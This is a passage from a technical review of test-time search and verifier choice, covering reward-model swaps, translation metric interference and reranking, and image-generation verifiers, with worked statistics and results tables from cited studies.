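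Results for ordinary best-of-N give some reason to expect an improvement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured it on five tasks with checkable answers, and accuracy kept rising with N for every scorer in the series except one small model on one task, so higher scores tended to mean more correct answers. No one has tested whether this holds when nearly half of the samples share one opening.

For adaptive allocation, AlpacaEval comes with an outside grade that Raman and colleagues did not use. As *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains, its standard measure has a GPT-4 model compare each answer with a reference answer. A version that corrects for length tracks rankings based on human votes best. This judge has biases of its own, but it would at least be separate from the reward model that directs the sampling. (Translation researchers often use a weaker check, grading with a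 different but related metric.)

One pass through AlpacaEval would probably not show whether an outside judge also prefers the adaptive answers. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the judge preferred the adaptive answers 51% of the time, as the reward model roughly does, it would take about 10,000 comparisons to put that result two standard errors above chance. A test with human raters would need about as many comparisons, and each would cost much more.

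### One swap against twelve pairs

The single reward-model swap for scaling-law guided search supports only the claim that, with a 1B Llama model on AIME 2024, the search collects more reward than best-of-N under two reward models trained on the same data. The swap involved only one policy model, so it can't show whether the gain depends on the combination of policy model and reward model.

Across the twelve pairs and three sets of prompts, the median win rate was above 0.50 in 35 of 36 cases, so adaptive allocation usually gets more reward from the same number of samples with policy models of this size. The exception was one pair on PKU-SafeRLHF, and a study that tested a single randomly chosen pair on that dataset would have had an 11 in 12 chance of missing it.

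But the twelve pairs include only three reward models, two of them built on Llama 3, so the grid tests variation among policy models better than variation among reward models. Raman and colleagues describe their method as compatible with any pair. It does run on any pair without extra training, but the PKU-SafeRLHF result shows that it doesn't always help. Someone considering the method for a new pair could first score a few dozen answers per prompt and check whether most of the score distributions are skewed to the left.

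## Machine translation, where gains were checked with other metrics and with human raters

The studies of scaling-law guided search and adaptive allocation graded answers with the same reward model that selected them. Translation researchers have better checks because they have many automatic quality metrics and regularly hire professional translators to rate the output. When a metric picks one translation from a pool, it serves as the reward model, and other metrics or human raters can then grade the chosen translation.

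### Two ways to select a translation

Lexical metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Neural metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are models trained on human ratings. Most of them also compare the translation with a reference, but quality-estimation metrics such as CometKiwi compare it only with the source text.

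*Quality-estimation reranking* is best-of-N with a quality-estimation metric as the reward model.

Metrics that need a reference can't be used this way, because nobody has a reference for a new text. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* solves this by letting the candidates serve as references for one another:

1. The policy model writes N translations.
2. The metric scores each candidate against every other candidate, treating the other one as the reference.
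3. The method averages each candidate's scores and returns the candidate with the highest average.

If u(y, y′) is the metric's score for translation y with y′ as the reference, the method picks the y that maximizes

(1/(N − 1)) · Σ u(y, y′),

where the sum runs over the other candidates. The policy model's samples stand in for the range of translations a human might have written, so the average estimates how well y would score against an unknown reference.

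Take the German sentence "Der Zug fällt heute aus", which means that today's train isn't running. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Quality-estimation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train is cancelled today" | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| B: "Today's train has been cancelled" | 0.8 | – | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| C: "The train falls out today" | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.45 | 0.40 |

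Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns A, and quality-estimation reranking returns B. Candidate C is a bad translation that neither method selects, but it affects the minimum Bayes risk result, because without C, A and B would tie at 0.8.

If the metric gave 1 to identical texts and 0 to all others, minimum Bayes risk decoding would become majority voting. It therefore depends on agreement within the pool as well as on the metric. It also takes more computation than quality estimation, with 16,256 comparisons for a pool of 128 translations instead of 128 scores.

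### Neural metrics showed a gain that human raters did not find

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested these methods by sampling 128 translations per source text, selecting with one metric at a time, and grading every set of selected translations with all the metrics. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the policy model writes a single translation by always taking the most probable next word.

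Selecting translations by MetricX, which predicts an error score, lowered that score from 1.58 to 0.656. Other neural metrics improved too, but chrF, which measures character overlap with the reference, fell from 57.2 to 50.3. That drop is hard to interpret on its own, because a good paraphrase also has less overlap. Someone using only neural metrics would have reported that the gain held under a different metric.

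Kovacs and colleagues then had professionals mark the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Judged by these errors, translations selected with a single metric were no better than those from greedy decoding, even though neural metrics not used for selection showed an improvement.

Only one person rated each segment, so the result for any one language pair is noisy. But MetricX predicts the kind of error score that this rating produces, so if its improvement had been real, the severity-weighted error total would have fallen by well over half. An effect that large should have been easy to see in 2,400 segments.

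### Why a second metric from the same family is a weak check

Two metrics can be wrong about the same translations. Suppose that each metric's score is the true quality plus an error that a whole family of metrics shares, plus an error of its own. Give the true quality a variance of 1, the shared error a variance of 2 and each metric's own error a variance of 1, all Gaussian and independent. Each metric then has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and two metrics from the family have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. If one metric selects the best of 128 candidates, these are the expected gains over a random pick, in standard deviations of true quality:

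| Grader | Gain |
|---|---|
| The metric that selected | 5.2 |
| Another metric from the same family | 3.9 |
| A metric with unrelated errors | 1.3 |
| True quality | 1.3 |

The second metric shows a smaller gain than the first, which looks like a sensible correction, but the gain is still three times too large. In general, the second metric overstates the true gain by a factor of

ρ₁₂ / (ρ₁ρ₂),

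where ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the two metrics, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their correlations with true quality. With unrelated errors, two metrics that each reach 0.5 would have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, and the factor would be 1. So if two metrics agree with each other much more than their accuracy explains, one is a poor check on the other.

The model can also produce the result that Kovacs and colleagues found. If greedy decoding is already 1.3 standard deviations better than an average sample, selection brings no true gain over it. The second metric still shows a gain of 2.6, because the greedy translation was not picked for its errors.

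*Adding Chocolate to MINT*, by Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), reports a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT and attributes such correlations to similar training data and architectures. The figure is across different texts, so the correlation among candidates for one text could be lower. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that the reference-based, source-only and hybrid versions of MetricX-24 all share a length bias. Access to a reference reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A study that selects with the source-only version and grades with the reference-based one would therefore count some of the selector's length bias as quality.

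### Averaging ranks over several metrics

One kind of selection did beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues. It used an ensemble of metrics, combined by rank:

1. Each metric ranks all the candidates for a source text.
2. The method averages each candidate's ranks.
3. It returns the candidate with the best average rank.

Ranks can be averaged across metrics even when the metrics use different scales, some of which run in opposite directions. They also limit the effect of one metric's error. Suppose a flawed translation ranks first of 128 under one metric and 60th under four others. Its average rank is about 48, so it loses to a translation that ranks tenth under all five.

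Which metrics an ensemble contains matters more than how many. In the model above, averaging many metrics from the same family cancels their individual errors but leaves the error they share, so the true gain rises from 1.3 to at most 1.5. Averaging two such families with unrelated errors raises it to about 1.8. If greedy decoding gains 1.3, the first ensemble beats it by at most 0.2 and the second by about 0.5.

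Selecting translations with an ensemble of metrics makes the gains harder to check, though, because a metric used for selection is no longer an independent test. A broad ensemble may use every available neural metric, which leaves human ratings as the only check that doesn't share errors with the selector. Ensembles used in image generation have the same problem.

### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues use the term *metric interference* for the problem of using the same or related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The interference is direct if the metric picks outputs, and indirect if it shapes the model's training, for example by filtering the training data. In their experiments, they found stronger effects from minimum Bayes risk decoding than from filtering.

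For decoding, they sampled 20 candidates per text from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. These are the results from English to Chinese:

| Selection by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

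chrF, COMET and BLEURT each reach their best value when they do the selecting. For the COMET selection, a study would report a gain if it graded with MetricX, a small loss with BLEURT and a large loss with chrF. The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT is unusual, since in the other three translation directions every pair of neural metrics agreed about the direction of change. It shows that related metrics don't always confirm each other's selections, but a researcher can't count on the disagreement appearing.

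Pombal and colleagues also looked at individual translations. They first replaced the 7B model with a 70B model, using greedy decoding for both so that no metric influenced the improvement. chrF and COMET moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. They then kept the 7B model but selected translations with COMET. Agreement fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. According to a published conversion table, humans would prefer the higher-scoring of two systems 95% of the time with a gap that large, but the table assumes that no metric helped produce the translations. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET, but less.

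The problem has also affected the field's main competition, the annual shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2024, a Tower-v2 system that selected by COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Pombal and some of his co-authors had helped build that system. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic results may favor systems that rerank candidates, and that the human ranking will replace them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, gives the final results. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the best systems.

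Reference translations aren't a perfect standard either. Kocmi and colleagues found that the human reference was in the top-rated group for only six of 15 language pairs. When other translations are better than the reference, a metric that rewards closeness to the reference can give them lower scores.

### Correcting the score without human ratings

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. To correct COMET scores, it works like this:

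1. Take translations from a system that made no use of COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model, in this case a random forest, to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. For the system that selected by COMET, replace its COMET scores with the predictions.

The predictions estimate the COMET score that a translation with those other scores would normally receive. The method needs no human labels, but it reduces the bias without removing it, because scores from related metrics are partly inflated in the same way.

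The test used the 2024 competition's human ratings for pairs of systems that included the Tower system. It measured soft pairwise accuracy, which compares two p-values for whether one system is better than the other, one from the human scores and one from the metric's scores. The accuracy is 1 if the p-values match exactly.

| Grader | All pairs | Pairs with another strong system |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
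| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank (an average of several metrics) | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction barely improved on uncorrected COMET, leading by 0.0001 across all pairs and 0.007 among strong systems. With other inputs and training systems it reached 0.866, but that score is probably too high because it was the best of 18 configurations scored on the same test data.

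Uncorrected COMET graded the translations at least as accurately as MetricX did, even though COMET had selected them, so the usual remedy of switching to a different neural metric would have gained nothing here. A weak metric with different errors can sometimes detect problems that several strong but related metrics miss. chrF was by far the least accurate metric on average, but it was the most accurate in four of the 11 language pairs, including English to Japanese, where it scored 0.77 and COMET scored 0.55.

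### A reranking study with separate graders

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations per text with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They selected the output with the quality-estimation metric CometKiwi-22, which they did not use for grading. They graded the results with two lexical metrics and four neural ones, and four bilingual annotators also graded translations from English to Japanese.

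In six well-resourced language pairs, scores on the neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. Some of the neural graders belong to the same COMET family as the selector, so their agreement alone would have been weak evidence. The annotators marked errors and rated 50 segments per model size on a scale from 0 to 100:

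| Policy model | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Human raters saw an improvement from selection at every model size. Small models with selection never overtook larger models on BLEU or chrF++, but the raters preferred the 3B model's selected translations to single samples from the 7B and 14B models. The 32B model's single samples still beat the 3B model's selections by about 5 points.

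With 50 segments, the smaller gains are uncertain. Assuming, as a guess, that the gain has a standard deviation of 25 points across segments, the standard error of the average gain is about 3.5 points. The gains for the 3B and 7B models would be far larger than that, unlike those for the 32B and 72B models. The 7B model's single samples also scored slightly below the 3B model's, another sign that these averages can be off by a few points.

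The baseline matters even more, because each single sample was drawn at random at a temperature of 1.0, like the pool, rather than by greedy decoding. The human evaluation therefore shows that CometKiwi-22 picks better translations than chance does, but not that selection beats greedy decoding. This is compatible with the study by Kovacs and colleagues, in which selection with single metrics failed to beat greedy decoding.

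For English to Icelandic, scores from the neural metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, while chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. In one example, CometKiwi-22 gave a garbled Icelandic translation 0.30. With 1,024 candidates to choose from, it selected one that was almost entirely in Chinese, an obvious failure, and gave it 0.80. The lexical metrics were right about Icelandic, but human ratings agreed with the neural metrics for Japanese, so neither kind of metric can be assumed correct when the two disagree.

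### When raters did prefer the selected translations

Before 2024, human evaluations had generally favored selection. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, a 2022 study that Freitag also worked on, professional translators rated translations from minimum Bayes risk decoding under several metrics and from beam search guided by the policy model's own probabilities. They rated selection with BLEURT significantly higher than both beam search and selection with the other metrics. Pombal and colleagues cite three more studies in which humans preferred quality-based selection.

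The conflict with the 2024 result may have arisen because translation models had improved by then. Metrics are good at rejecting the many bad translations a weak model produces, but a strong model's candidates differ in subtler ways. Two findings fit this explanation. Human-rated gains in the study by Tan and colleagues were much larger for the 3B and 7B models than for the 72B model, and metrics in Pombal and colleagues' comparison were much less accurate among strong systems. A direct test would still require running the 2022 and 2024 policy models with the same metrics, baselines and raters.

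More recent data suggest that the usual metrics no longer work well for the best translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took about 200 source texts in each of two language pairs from the 2025 competition and drew eight translations of each text at random from up to 18 systems. They then changed the scorer while keeping each set of translations and the human ratings fixed. They tried both metrics and language models as scorers. The language models compared every pair of translations in both orders, and the translation with the most wins minus losses ranked first.

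The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for random ordering and 100 for perfect agreement with the human ratings, and the percentage of texts for which the scorer picked the best translation:

| Scorer | Chinese, τ | Chinese, best picked | Russian, τ | Russian, best picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.6 | 15.2 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| MetricX-24 (hybrid, XXL) | 2.3 | 18.2 | 6.4 | 17.5 |
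| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 16.7 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 20.8 | 19.7 | 30.8 | 36.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash as judge | 22.4 | 20.2 | 30.6 | 36.0 |

CometKiwi-22, which produced the human-rated gains for Tan and colleagues, is close to useless on these pools. Both the language pairs and the candidates differ from theirs. Their pools were random samples from one model, often a small one, while these come from competing systems, including some of the strongest available. Some of those systems may also have used similar metrics in training or selection, and the resulting interference would lower the correlations further. A metric that works as a reward model for one policy model can therefore fail for another, even on the same task.

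Wu and colleagues conclude that the judges consistently beat the metrics. The evidence is strong for Russian. For Chinese, the judges order the whole pool better, but they have only a small advantage in the top pick, which is what matters for selection. Gemini-3.5-Flash, when allowed to reason first, had the highest τ of any scorer for Chinese but picked the best translation only 17.7% of the time, slightly less often than MetricX-24. With 198 texts, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

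For their own competition entry, Wu and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-Flash to choose between translations by GPT-5.4 and by Gemini-3.5-Flash itself. Pombal and colleagues point out that language-model judges tend to favor output from their own family. The test on the 2025 translations can't rule out this preference, because those pools predate Gemini-3.5-Flash and contain none of its translations.

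## Image generation, where each verifier favors its own idea of quality

Translation metrics from the same family tend to agree, so one is a weak check on another. The usual image verifiers agree much less, because some measure how well an image matches its prompt and others measure how attractive it looks. Grading with a different verifier is therefore more informative for images, and it often shows that one kind of quality rises as another falls. But most verifier swaps in this field test whether search beats no search, rather than whether one search method beats another.

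### How search works on images

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in a few dozen steps until an image remains. If the model adds no randomness along the way, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image, so a method can search for a good starting noise. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared three ways to search:

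- *Random search* is best-of-N with a different starting noise for each image.
- *Zero-order search* tries several small changes to one starting noise, moves to the one that gives the best image, and repeats.
- *Search over paths* works on half-finished images. It adds fresh noise to each one to create variants, denoises them a little further, and keeps the best. Verifiers can't judge noisy images, so they score a quick estimate of the finished one.

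Autoregressive image models generate a sequence of tokens, so beam search works much as it does for text. It needs early tokens that contain information about the whole image. Many models generate tokens row by row from the top left corner, so the first ones may show only a patch of wall. Newer models instead generate the coarse structure of the whole image first, then the finer detail.

Three verifiers appear in most studies. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches its prompt. Aesthetic Score predicts how people would rate the image's looks and ignores the prompt. ImageReward was trained on human ratings and rankings that cover both prompt match and looks. Ma and colleagues also used an ensemble that averages the ranks from all three, like the metric ensembles in translation.

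### One score rises as another falls

Ma and colleagues ran random search with FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, on the 200 prompts of DrawBench. For each prompt, they chose one of 96 images and graded it with every verifier. Gemini 1.5 Flash served as an outside grader and rated the images from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including how accurately they followed the prompt and their visual quality.

| Selection by | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini |
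|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each verifier gives the best result on its own measure. Selecting by Aesthetic Score lowers CLIPScore, and selecting by CLIPScore lowers Aesthetic Score.

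The table also allows a rough estimate of how strongly the verifiers' scores correlate across images for the same prompt. In the Gaussian model, selecting by one score changes a second score by ρ times as much as selecting by the second score would, where ρ is the correlation between the two. Selecting by Aesthetic Score changed CLIPScore by −0.02, while selecting by CLIPScore changed it by +0.11, so ρ is about −0.2. The reverse calculation (−0.11 against +0.59) also gives about −0.2. ImageReward correlates with CLIPScore at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 and hardly at all with Aesthetic Score. All of these correlations are well below the one reported across texts for COMET and BLEURT in translation.

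The best verifier depends on the task. On T2I-CompBench, which checks whether colors, shapes, textures, positions and counts match the prompt, ImageReward did best in all six categories. The ensemble came second, probably because it includes Aesthetic Score, which when used alone gave worse results than no search in five categories.

### Beating no search and beating a rival

The claim that search helps under every verifier is much weaker than the claim that method A beats method B under every verifier. In the Gaussian model, best-of-N helps with any verifier whose scores correlate positively with the grade, so the first claim is mostly about the verifiers. It can still fail, as it did for Aesthetic Score on T2I-CompBench. When the baseline is another search method, both methods' results change with the verifier, so the winner can change even if both always beat no search.

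Ma and colleagues' DrawBench results can test both claims. These are differences in Gemini's rating:

| Verifier | Random search over no search | Random search over zero-order search | Random search over search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | +1.75 | +0.14 | +0.18 |
| CLIPScore | +1.86 | +0.67 | +0.70 |
| ImageReward | +2.80 | +0.87 | +0.76 |
| Ensemble | +3.89 | +0.93 | +1.34 |

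Random search wins every comparison, but its leads over the other methods are small, and the results have no error margins. If the difference in rating between two images for the same prompt has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, the standard error over 200 prompts is about 0.7 points. All four gains over no search would then exceed two standard errors, but none of the leads over the other methods would.

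Ma and colleagues conclude that no single combination of verifier and algorithm is best for every task. No algorithm in this table wins with one verifier and loses with another, so their evidence comes from changing the task and the measure. On ImageNet, where one standard measure also penalizes a lack of variety, random search made the images too similar. The other two algorithms reduced this problem, but the three algorithms were compared using only one verifier.

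### Beam search against random search

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, used Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model that builds an image at 13 scales from coarse to fine. They first generated 195 images per prompt and changed only the verifier that picked the best one. An extended version of T2I-CompBench supplied the grades. The table gives the score without search and the change from it under each verifier:

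| Category | No search | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Ensemble | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.75 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Texture | 0.61 | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Spatial | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Counting | 0.54 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
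| Complex | 0.39 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Searching with Aesthetic Score again gives no improvement over no search in any category. LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, is far better than the other verifiers at judging positions, but it takes 500 milliseconds per image, compared with 25 for ImageReward. Vision-language models also make mistakes that search can exploit. In an example from *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), the prompt asked for a clock showing 4:45, and the search found an image with "4:45" written on the clock face.

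Riise and colleagues then compared beam search with random search on DrawBench under four verifiers. The table gives beam search's lead with 195 images each:

| Verifier | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | +0.30 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| CLIPScore | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| ImageReward | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Ensemble | +0.37 | +0.06 | +0.28 |

Beam search always finds images that score higher on the verifier guiding it. Its lead on the other measures is smaller and less consistent. When CLIPScore guides the search, both other measures fall slightly, although with 390 images they rise slightly instead. The ensemble includes all three measures, so the last row has no independent measure of quality.

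The results on the extended T2I-CompBench are better evidence, because separate models do the grading. With ImageReward as the verifier, Riise and colleagues found that beam search beat random search in five categories and tied in the sixth. With LLaVA-OneVision, it was ahead in five and behind in one. Its leads were at most 0.03, but it also needed 46% fewer passes through the model, because its candidates share their early scales. On GenEval, which uses object detectors to check images against prompts, they compared beam search only with no search, so the increase from 0.67 to 0.83 doesn't show whether beam search is better than random search.

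So beam search's advantage over random search has support from five verifiers in all, though no benchmark covered all five.

### The comparison with diffusion models

The claim in the title, that autoregressive models beat diffusion models, has weaker support. Riise and colleagues compared their results with Ma and colleagues' published figures for FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, six times as many as Infinity-2B. They report that Infinity with beam search scores higher on all three DrawBench measures. But each figure comes from a separate run in which the same measure also selected the images.

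Using the same verifier on both sides gives a different result. These are the leads of Infinity with beam search (390 images) over FLUX with random search (96 images), assuming that both groups computed the scores in the same way:

| Verifier on both sides | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | +1.37 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| CLIPScore | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
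| ImageReward | +0.35 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Ensemble | +0.86 | +0.02 | +0.09 |

With a single verifier, Infinity wins on that verifier's own measure but loses four of the six comparisons on other measures. It wins the other two, both on Aesthetic Score, where it already led by 0.27 without search. Infinity leads on all three measures only with the ensemble.

The comparison on T2I-CompBench has a similar problem, because Riise and colleagues used a different verifier for each model. Infinity with LLaVA-OneVision beat FLUX with the ensemble in all six categories. When ImageReward selects for both models, FLUX scores higher on spatial relations (0.32 against 0.30) and counting (0.68 against 0.62). Infinity still improves more from search than FLUX in five of the six categories, although it had 195 images to choose from and FLUX had 64. Search may well help Infinity more, but the evidence that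 it produces better images than FLUX depends on which verifier each model uses.

### Eight verifiers, an ensemble and an oracle

Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, tested the widest range of verifiers. Their main model, FlexTok, orders its tokens so that even the first one decodes into a whole, if vague, image. They ran the same beam search on GenEval with eight verifiers, with a rank-averaging ensemble of all eight, and with GenEval's own checker as an oracle. These are the percentages correct overall and in three of the six categories:

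| Verifier | Two objects | Position | Counting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 16 | 59 | 57 |
| Aesthetic Score | 68 | 13 | 50 | 59 |
| Likelihood (the model's own probabilities) | 66 | 14 | 63 | 60 |
| Grounded SAM (object detection and fixed rules) | 51 | 31 | 58 | 60 |
| PickScore (human preference) | 69 | 12 | 70 | 61 |
| CycleReward (text match) | 69 | 18 | 59 | 62 |
| CLIPScore | 72 | 20 | 63 | 63 |
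| HPSv2 (human preference) | 77 | 16 | 74 | 66 |
| ImageReward | 81 | 27 | 71 | 67 |
| Ensemble | 74 | 17 | 74 | 67 |
| Oracle | 83 | 41 | 81 | 76 |

Search raises overall accuracy with every verifier, but it lowers accuracy in some categories. Selecting by Aesthetic Score lowers counting accuracy by nine points. Grounded SAM is the best of the eight verifiers on position, but it lowers accuracy on images with two objects. The best verifiers gain only 10 of the oracle's 19 points, so better verifiers could still improve accuracy a lot.

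Gao, Rezaei and colleagues also scored the selected images with each verifier. The images each verifier selected ranked first on that verifier's own score. The ensemble's images usually ranked second and had the best average rank. This ranking favors the ensemble, because every verifier used for grading also helped select its images. On GenEval accuracy, the ensemble only tied with ImageReward.

All of these runs compare beam search with no search, but the paper's main claim is that beam search helps models with ordered tokens more than models that write tokens row by row. The authors tested this claim mainly with CLIPScore. On 300 photo captions, beam search raised FlexTok's CLIPScore from 80.4 to 93.4 and that of a matched row-by-row model from 79.1 to 81.6. CLIPScore both guided the search and graded the results, so part of this difference could come from exploiting CLIPScore. When ImageReward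 guided the search, FlexTok again gained more than the row-by-row model, but its GenEval accuracy improved less than its ImageReward score.

A longer search makes the risk clearer. When search steps increased from 64 to 256, FlexTok's CLIPScore rose from 98.3 to 111.5, but its ImageReward fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

### When the guiding score ranks methods wrongly

The choice of grader can reverse a comparison between two methods. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) ran several search methods with ImageReward as the guide and a budget equal to four full images. They graded the results with ImageReward, GenEval and human ratings of how well the images matched their prompts. DSearch is a tree search over the denoising steps. Progressive seed pruning, their own method, starts with eight noises, then keeps four after a quarter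 of the steps and two after half.

| Diffusion model and method | ImageReward | GenEval | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.594 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSearch | 0.783 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, seed pruning | 0.827 | 0.574 | 0.624 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, best-of-4 | 1.098 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, DSearch | 1.186 | 0.589 | 0.649 |
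| Stable Diffusion XL, seed pruning | 1.224 | 0.645 | 0.713 |

On both models, DSearch beats best-of-4 by ImageReward but loses by GenEval and human rating. It beats no search on all three measures, so comparing it only with no search would have hidden this reversal. Seed pruning leads on all three measures, which suggests that diffusion models can benefit from more than random search.

*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) varied both the verifier and the grader for its own method, which generates many drafts that take little compute and finishes the best one. The ImageReward score rose by 270% when ImageReward both selected and graded, compared with 40% for the preference model HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore, a measure of text match. These percentages aren't comparable, because ImageReward has no natural zero. Its average rose from 0.33 to about 1.22, and the same gain from a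 lower starting score would be a larger percentage. More usefully, general vision-language models used as verifiers improved all the measures by 6 to 14%.

These percentages again compare search with no search. Rawal and colleagues used one verifier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to compare rival methods. The winner also depended on how they measured compute. With a large budget, breadth-first search, which scores unfinished images repeatedly, was slightly ahead of best-of-N at an equal number of denoising passes. It was behind at equal running time because each call to the verifier takes time. Replacing a fast verifier with a slow one could therefore reverse the ranking even if both gave every image the same score.

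## Changing the kind of verifier: outcome, process, generative and agentic scorers

The usual image verifiers reward different qualities, but most of them score an image in a single pass. Text verifiers also differ in how they work. Some are outcome or process reward models that return only scores, while generative verifiers write out a check before deciding, and agentic verifiers can run programs or inspect files. Switching to a different kind of verifier tests more than switching between two process reward models, because it changes the information used for the score and the mistakes the verifier is likely to make. The result is also harder to interpret, because the new verifier usually differs in base model, size, training set and compute use as well.

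### What else changes with the kind

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, built a verifier that checks math solutions over several rounds, once forward from the premises and once backward from the answer, and can run Python code. They report that in best-of-128 selection on MATH-500, their verifier, based on Qwen3-4B, reached 79.0%, which is 25.2 percentage points above the best outcome reward model, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, at 53.8%. Both chose from the same candidate pools, but the verifiers differ in almost every respect. Other results from the same experiment help separate the causes. Here, "plain judge" means a language model that reasons once about a solution and gives a verdict.

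| Base model | Plain judge | Agentic verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 72.4 | 79.0 |

Replacing the plain judge with an agentic verifier adds 15.4 points with Llama and 6.6 with Qwen. Changing the base model from Llama to Qwen adds 27.2 points for the plain judge and 18.4 for the agentic verifier, so the base model matters more than the kind of verifier. Skywork's reward model is also derived from Llama, and the agentic Llama verifier scores only 6.8 points higher.

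Part of that lead could still come from training data, because Skywork's model was trained on preferences between answers and the agentic verifier was trained to predict correctness. Compute also differs, since the agentic verifier generates about 8,300 tokens per check, the plain judge about 2,600, and Skywork's model none.

### Four kinds of reward model under one protocol

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, removed most of these differences. They trained four kinds of reward model from the same base model, on the same questions and candidate solutions:

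- The *discriminative outcome* model reads a solution once and outputs the probability that its final answer is correct.
- The *discriminative process* model outputs such a probability for each step, and the lowest one becomes the solution's score.
- The *generative outcome* model writes a critique that ends in "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", averaged over several critiques.
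- The *generative process* model writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first wrong one, and then gives a final "Yes" or "No", which is scored the same way.

To train the generative models, Lee and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, write critiques and kept only those whose verdicts matched the known labels.

The main test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 domains, including law, health, history and engineering. It had 5,750 training questions and 2,063 test questions. The reward models had 14 billion parameters, and the generative ones wrote ten critiques per solution. These are the best-of-16 accuracies for five policy models:

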